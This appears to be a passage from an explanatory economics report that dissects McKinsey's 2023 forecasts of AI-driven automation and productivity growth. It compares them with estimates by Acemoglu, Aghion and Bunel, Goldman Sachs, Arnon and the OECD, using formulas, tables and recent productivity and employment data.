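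McKinsey's forecast of how many people will change occupation has not risen as the technology has advanced. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) compares the new forecast of 11 million switches with McKinsey's 2023 forecast of 12 million by 2030. The new forecast also covers a longer period. Many of the switches would still be difficult. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, Catlin (2026), the institute's director, expects an average of 770,000 workers a year to move into a different occupational group, 3.6 times the historical rate.

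Generative AI raised the 2023 estimates of automation potential most for expert and managerial work, and Eloundou and colleagues found greater exposure in higher-paid jobs. Yet Gioino reports that low earners are 7.6 times as likely as high earners to need to change occupation. Estrada partly explains this by noting that McKinsey expects AI mostly to help people in management and law do their jobs, so a high automation score can mean that a lawyer's job changes, whereas a clerk may lose theirs.

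### How many businesses use AI

AI adoption is much lower in official surveys than in McKinsey's own, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI. In August 2025 the US Census Bureau found that just under 10 percent of firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4 percent in autumn 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. Use has probably grown since. Much of the gap between the surveys is probably due to company size, since McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies, while most firms in the official samples are small.

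None of these surveys measures the share of work hours that machines have taken over. They count a firm as a user whether it has automated half its office work or drafts an occasional email with a chatbot. But the share of workers in firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it, because large firms use AI more.

Low use in 2025 doesn't rule out McKinsey's fast scenario, because a Bass curve starts slowly even when it later rises steeply. But with use that low, automating 27 percent of US work hours by 2030 would be difficult, because many firms would have to start using AI and then, within a few years, hand over much of their work to it or to other machines.

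## The productivity forecast and what outside economists make of it

To forecast productivity, McKinsey converted automated time into output. It took the hours that machines would have taken over by 2040 in its adoption scenarios and expressed them as a number of full-time workers. It then multiplied that number by GDP per worker and added the result to GDP in 2022. If $Y$ is GDP in 2022, $L$ the workforce and $A$ the number of workers whose time machines have taken over,

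$$Y_{2040}=Y+A\cdot\frac{Y}{L}=Y\left(1+\frac{A}{L}\right)$$

If the workforce stays the same size, the percentage gain in output therefore equals the share of working time automated. For example, an economy of 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year has an output of $10 million. If machines take over ten workers' worth of time and those ten people do other work, output rises to $11 million.

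McKinsey published the results as yearly rates, which makes them look closer together than they are. Over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, the top rate for all automation technologies, 3.4 percentage points a year, would add about 83 percent to output, and the bottom rate, 0.5 points, would add about 9 percent. Generative AI's 0.1 to 0.6 points would add between 2 and 11 percent. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, that is roughly $2 trillion to $11 trillion a year, which covers both of McKinsey's dollar ranges for generative AI.

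By this formula, 83 percent more output requires machines to have taken over about 83 percent of working time by 2040. Machines cannot take over more than all the work people did in 2022, so the formula allows output to at most double by 2040, which is growth of 3.9 percent a year. McKinsey's fast scenario is close to that limit.

The report on McKinsey's website gives a range of 0.5 to 3.4 points for all technologies, while an abridged McKinsey text on the website of Campus Vejle, a Danish college, gives 0.2 to 3.3. McKinsey probably revised the numbers after publication. The change matters most at the low end, where it raises the gain by 2040 from about 4 percent to 9 percent. Both versions give 0.1 to 0.6 points for generative AI.

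### What the displaced workers do next

The whole gain in McKinsey's formula comes from displaced workers. Machines produce what these workers used to produce, and McKinsey assumed that the workers return to work elsewhere at today's productivity, so they produce as much as they did before.

If the ten displaced people in the economy of 100 workers find jobs in which they produce half as much as before, output rises by 5 percent instead of 10. If none of them finds work, output stays the same, but output per hour rises by 11 percent because 90 people now produce what 100 did. McKinsey called its forecast one of labour productivity, but the assumption about re-employment determines total output.

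The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Workers in 2040 will probably be more productive than today's even without automation, so today's productivity may be too low an estimate. But a displaced clerk who moves into a worse-paid job would produce less. The formula also counts each returning worker as producing the average GDP per worker, part of which comes from buildings, vehicles and machines that someone would have to pay for.

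McKinsey also left out general equilibrium effects, such as lower pay in care homes if many former office workers look for jobs there at once. If AI makes accounting cheap, companies may buy more of it, and customers may spend what they save on haircuts, which AI does little to speed up. Spending on haircuts would then hold back average productivity growth, which economists call a Baumol effect, because it shifts spending towards work whose productivity grows slowly.

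### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. Under this theorem, when a technology cuts the cost of some tasks, the whole economy gains roughly the percentage saving multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. If marking essays made up 2 percent of the economy and software cut its cost by a quarter, the economy would gain about 0.5 percent.

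Acemoglu took the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI to be 19.9 percent and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves about 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would cut labour costs in them by 27 percent, and labour makes up 57 percent of the cost, so

$$0.199\times0.23\times0.27\times0.57\approx0.007$$

Acemoglu first estimated a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7 percent after ten years, or 0.07 points a year. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent, arguing that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while later uses would depend more on context and judgement.

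The formula explains only part of the gap with McKinsey's estimate. The main disagreement is about how much work AI will take over. If AI saves 27 percent of the time on 4.6 percent of tasks, it frees about 1.2 percent of working time. McKinsey would count all of that time as extra output, which over ten years is 0.12 points a year, just inside its range for generative AI. To reach McKinsey's upper figure of 0.6 points, AI would have to free about five times as much time.

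Acemoglu's description of McKinsey's forecast makes the gap between their estimates look larger. In a 2024 Fortune essay, he wrote that McKinsey expected yearly GDP growth to rise by 3 to 4 percentage points until 2040. That resembles the top of McKinsey's range for all automation technologies, including robots, and is more than five times its highest figure for generative AI. The 2024 version of his paper also gave $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion as McKinsey's estimate for generative AI, but that range was McKinsey's total for all types of AI. An MIT Sloan article on the paper repeated the range as McKinsey's estimate of yearly growth.

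### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but changed three of its four inputs, and got a result almost ten times as large as his.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
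| Total factor productivity after ten years | +0.7% | +6.8% |

The exposed share accounts for a factor of three, the share worth automating for a factor of about two, and the saving for about one and a half. Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 percentage points a year when they combined the lowest values they considered plausible, and 1.24 when they combined the highest.

Their 60 percent for exposure comes from a study that scored the abilities a job requires, a looser test than asking whether AI could do particular tasks. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, gives better evidence that Acemoglu's 20 percent is too low. It traces the number to a classification by Eloundou and colleagues, who gave a score of 0.5 to a category of tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu read the score as 50 percent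 of the work and left the category out. Including those tasks, Arnon put exposure at 40 percent of labour income. This correction alone would only double Acemoglu's estimate, to 0.14 points a year.

The weakest input to Acemoglu's estimate is the 23 percent share of tasks worth automating. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu held it constant for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they had been doing, the same study implies a share of about 50 percent after ten years. Aghion and Bunel used that figure, which may be too high for work where mistakes are expensive and people have to check the output carefully.

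The 27 percent saving is the average from two early experiments, one with customer service agents and one with people doing professional writing. The writers used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, and current models can do far more. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's calculation with one that puts newer data from the AI developer Anthropic into the same formula, and attributes the entire difference in results to the time saved per task. Even if AI did every affected task at no cost, however, Acemoglu's other inputs would limit the gain to 2.6 percent over ten years. Better models could raise the estimate much further by increasing the number of tasks worth automating.

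Another objection is that the calculation leaves out too much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu had no good grounds for dismissing growth from improvements to tasks that machines already do and from new tasks for people. For example, AI might replace expensive quality-control machinery in a factory without replacing any human work. McKinsey's formula also leaves out this kind of gain because it counts only human hours.

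Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate based on earlier technologies rather than on counting tasks. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in Europe when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI had a similar effect, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The comparison shows how large such a gain would be by historical standards, but it assumes that AI is comparable to electricity, which is the point in dispute.

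### Goldman Sachs and the later estimates

Goldman Sachs had published a much larger estimate than McKinsey's in March 2023. Its economists examined 13 of 39 types of work activity across more than 900 occupations, leaving out outdoor and physical jobs, and counted tasks up to the middle of a seven-point scale of difficulty. They concluded that generative AI could eventually automate a quarter of work tasks and raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for ten years. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a news report, gives the cumulative gain as 15 percent. The bank's economists attributed the gap between their estimate and Acemoglu's to different assumptions about how many tasks would be automated and what displaced workers would go on to produce. McKinsey's result also depends on an assumption about what displaced workers produce.

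Goldman's forecast covers a ten-year period that begins only once AI is in wide use, so slow productivity growth in the 2020s would not refute it. The bank noted that earlier productivity booms started about 20 years after the technological breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology.

McKinsey's generative AI figure looks modest beside other forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists it with 13 others, most of which at least partly exceed its upper end of 0.6 percentage points. One of the others came from Martin Neil Baily, an adviser on the McKinsey report, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. A month before McKinsey published, they suggested that if AI made cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work made up 60 percent of the economy, output would rise by 18 percent over ten years. They expected faster innovation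 to add more.

The forecasts in the list are not independent, so similar results may only show that several economists relied on the same early study. The Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points largely from Goldman and from Baily and colleagues. Among the more cautious forecasts, Arnon and a study by the International Monetary Fund both reused the 23 percent figure from computer vision.

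Arnon added a timetable to Acemoglu's formula. In the resulting projection, generative AI adds 0.01 percentage points to US productivity growth in 2025 and 0.18 points in 2030, and its contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032. Growth then returns almost to its old rate as employers run out of profitable uses, but the economy is permanently larger. Productivity is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would otherwise have been, and nearly 3 percent higher by 2055.

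Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have tended to find larger gains. Their models include some of the general equilibrium effects that McKinsey omitted, such as cheaper supplies for other industries and the Baumol effect. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, and as much as 50 percent less in the rest of the G7. G7 productivity growth averaged 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to OECD figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 US industries and finds a gain of up to 0.9 points in total factor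 productivity.

*AI meets trade* (2026), another OECD paper, estimates the gain in real income per head at 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. It also finds that countries that adopt AI slowly can benefit from cheaper imports made with AI, an effect that McKinsey's formula does not include.

### The estimates on one scale

Some of these figures are for labour productivity and others for total factor productivity. A gain in total factor productivity makes new equipment more worthwhile, and the extra equipment raises output per worker further, so in the long run the labour productivity gain is about 1.5 times as large. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity in the same scenarios. The table below uses the multiple of 1.5 wherever economists published only total factor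 productivity.

| Estimate | Technology and place | Published measure | Labour productivity growth, points a year | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2023 | Generative AI, world | Labour productivity | 0.1–0.6 | +1–6% |
| McKinsey, 2023 | All automation, world | Labour productivity | 0.5–3.4 | +5–40% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Generative AI, US | Labour productivity | Just under 1.5 | +15% |
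| Acemoglu | AI, US | Total factor productivity | 0.1 | +1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | AI, advanced economies | Total factor productivity | 1.0 | +10% |
| Arnon | Generative AI, US | Total factor productivity | 0.2 | +2% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | AI, US and Britain | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 | +4–14% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | AI, US | Total factor productivity | Up to 1.4 | Up to +14% |

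On this scale, Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of McKinsey's range for generative AI, and Arnon's is inside it. McKinsey's figure also covers poorer countries, where low wages delay automation, so one would expect it to be lower than the American estimates. The 3.4 points for all automation is much higher than the other figures.

Models in which AI learns to do practically everything produce far higher growth estimates. Cunningham cites one by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. In such models, machines keep adding to the workforce after they have taken over all human work. McKinsey's formula excludes any gains after that point, so it cannot describe this case.

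### US productivity so far

American productivity was falling when McKinsey published its forecast. CFO Dive reported at the time that output per hour had dropped 0.8 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2023. Productivity has since recovered, rising 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

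The swing of almost three points is about five times McKinsey's highest estimate of generative AI's effect, and much of it must have other causes, such as the end of post-pandemic disruption. Single quarters are even less informative. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 3.6 percent in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

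An effect of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points is hard to detect in productivity data. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mostly because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. That revision is twice McKinsey's lower figure. If yearly growth typically strays from its trend by 1.5 points, the average over ten years would still be uncertain by about half a point, the full width of McKinsey's range. Economists also can't observe how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

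The data are more informative about the fast scenario for all technologies. Even if automation had supplied 2.1 points a year since 2022, as much as the entire latest yearly gain, it would have to supply about 3.8 points in each of the remaining 14 years to average 3.4 points until 2040. Adoption may well speed up, but US productivity growth has so far been slower than this scenario requires.

Data on individual companies can separate heavy users of AI from light ones. An August 2026 study by Tania Babina and colleagues, summarised by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, covers 2018 to 2024 and compares companies by how fast the share of AI specialists in their workforce grew. A company one standard deviation above another on this measure had 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker over the six years, or about one point a year. Most of that period predates ChatGPT, and thriving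 companies may simply hire more specialists. Some of the extra sales could also have come from competitors, so the result cannot be scaled up to the whole economy.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data are more directly relevant to McKinsey's assumption that displaced workers return to productive jobs. Arnon found that US employment in occupations that AI could perform entirely fell sharply in 2024, to 0.75 percent below its 2021 level. Those occupations make up only about 1 percent of all jobs. Employment in occupations where AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the tasks was still growing, but much more slowly than before 2022.

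In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find a similar gap across the workforce. The gap among young workers is what one would expect if employers were giving beginners' work to AI, and it suggests that automation can reduce hiring well before the effect is visible in total employment.

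McKinsey's forecast depends on where those young people went, which the 19 percent gap doesn't show. A graduate who cannot find a first job in software and becomes an electrician may produce as much as McKinsey assumed. If the same graduate works part-time in a café instead, the economy gains much less from the automation, even though the software company's output per hour has gone up.
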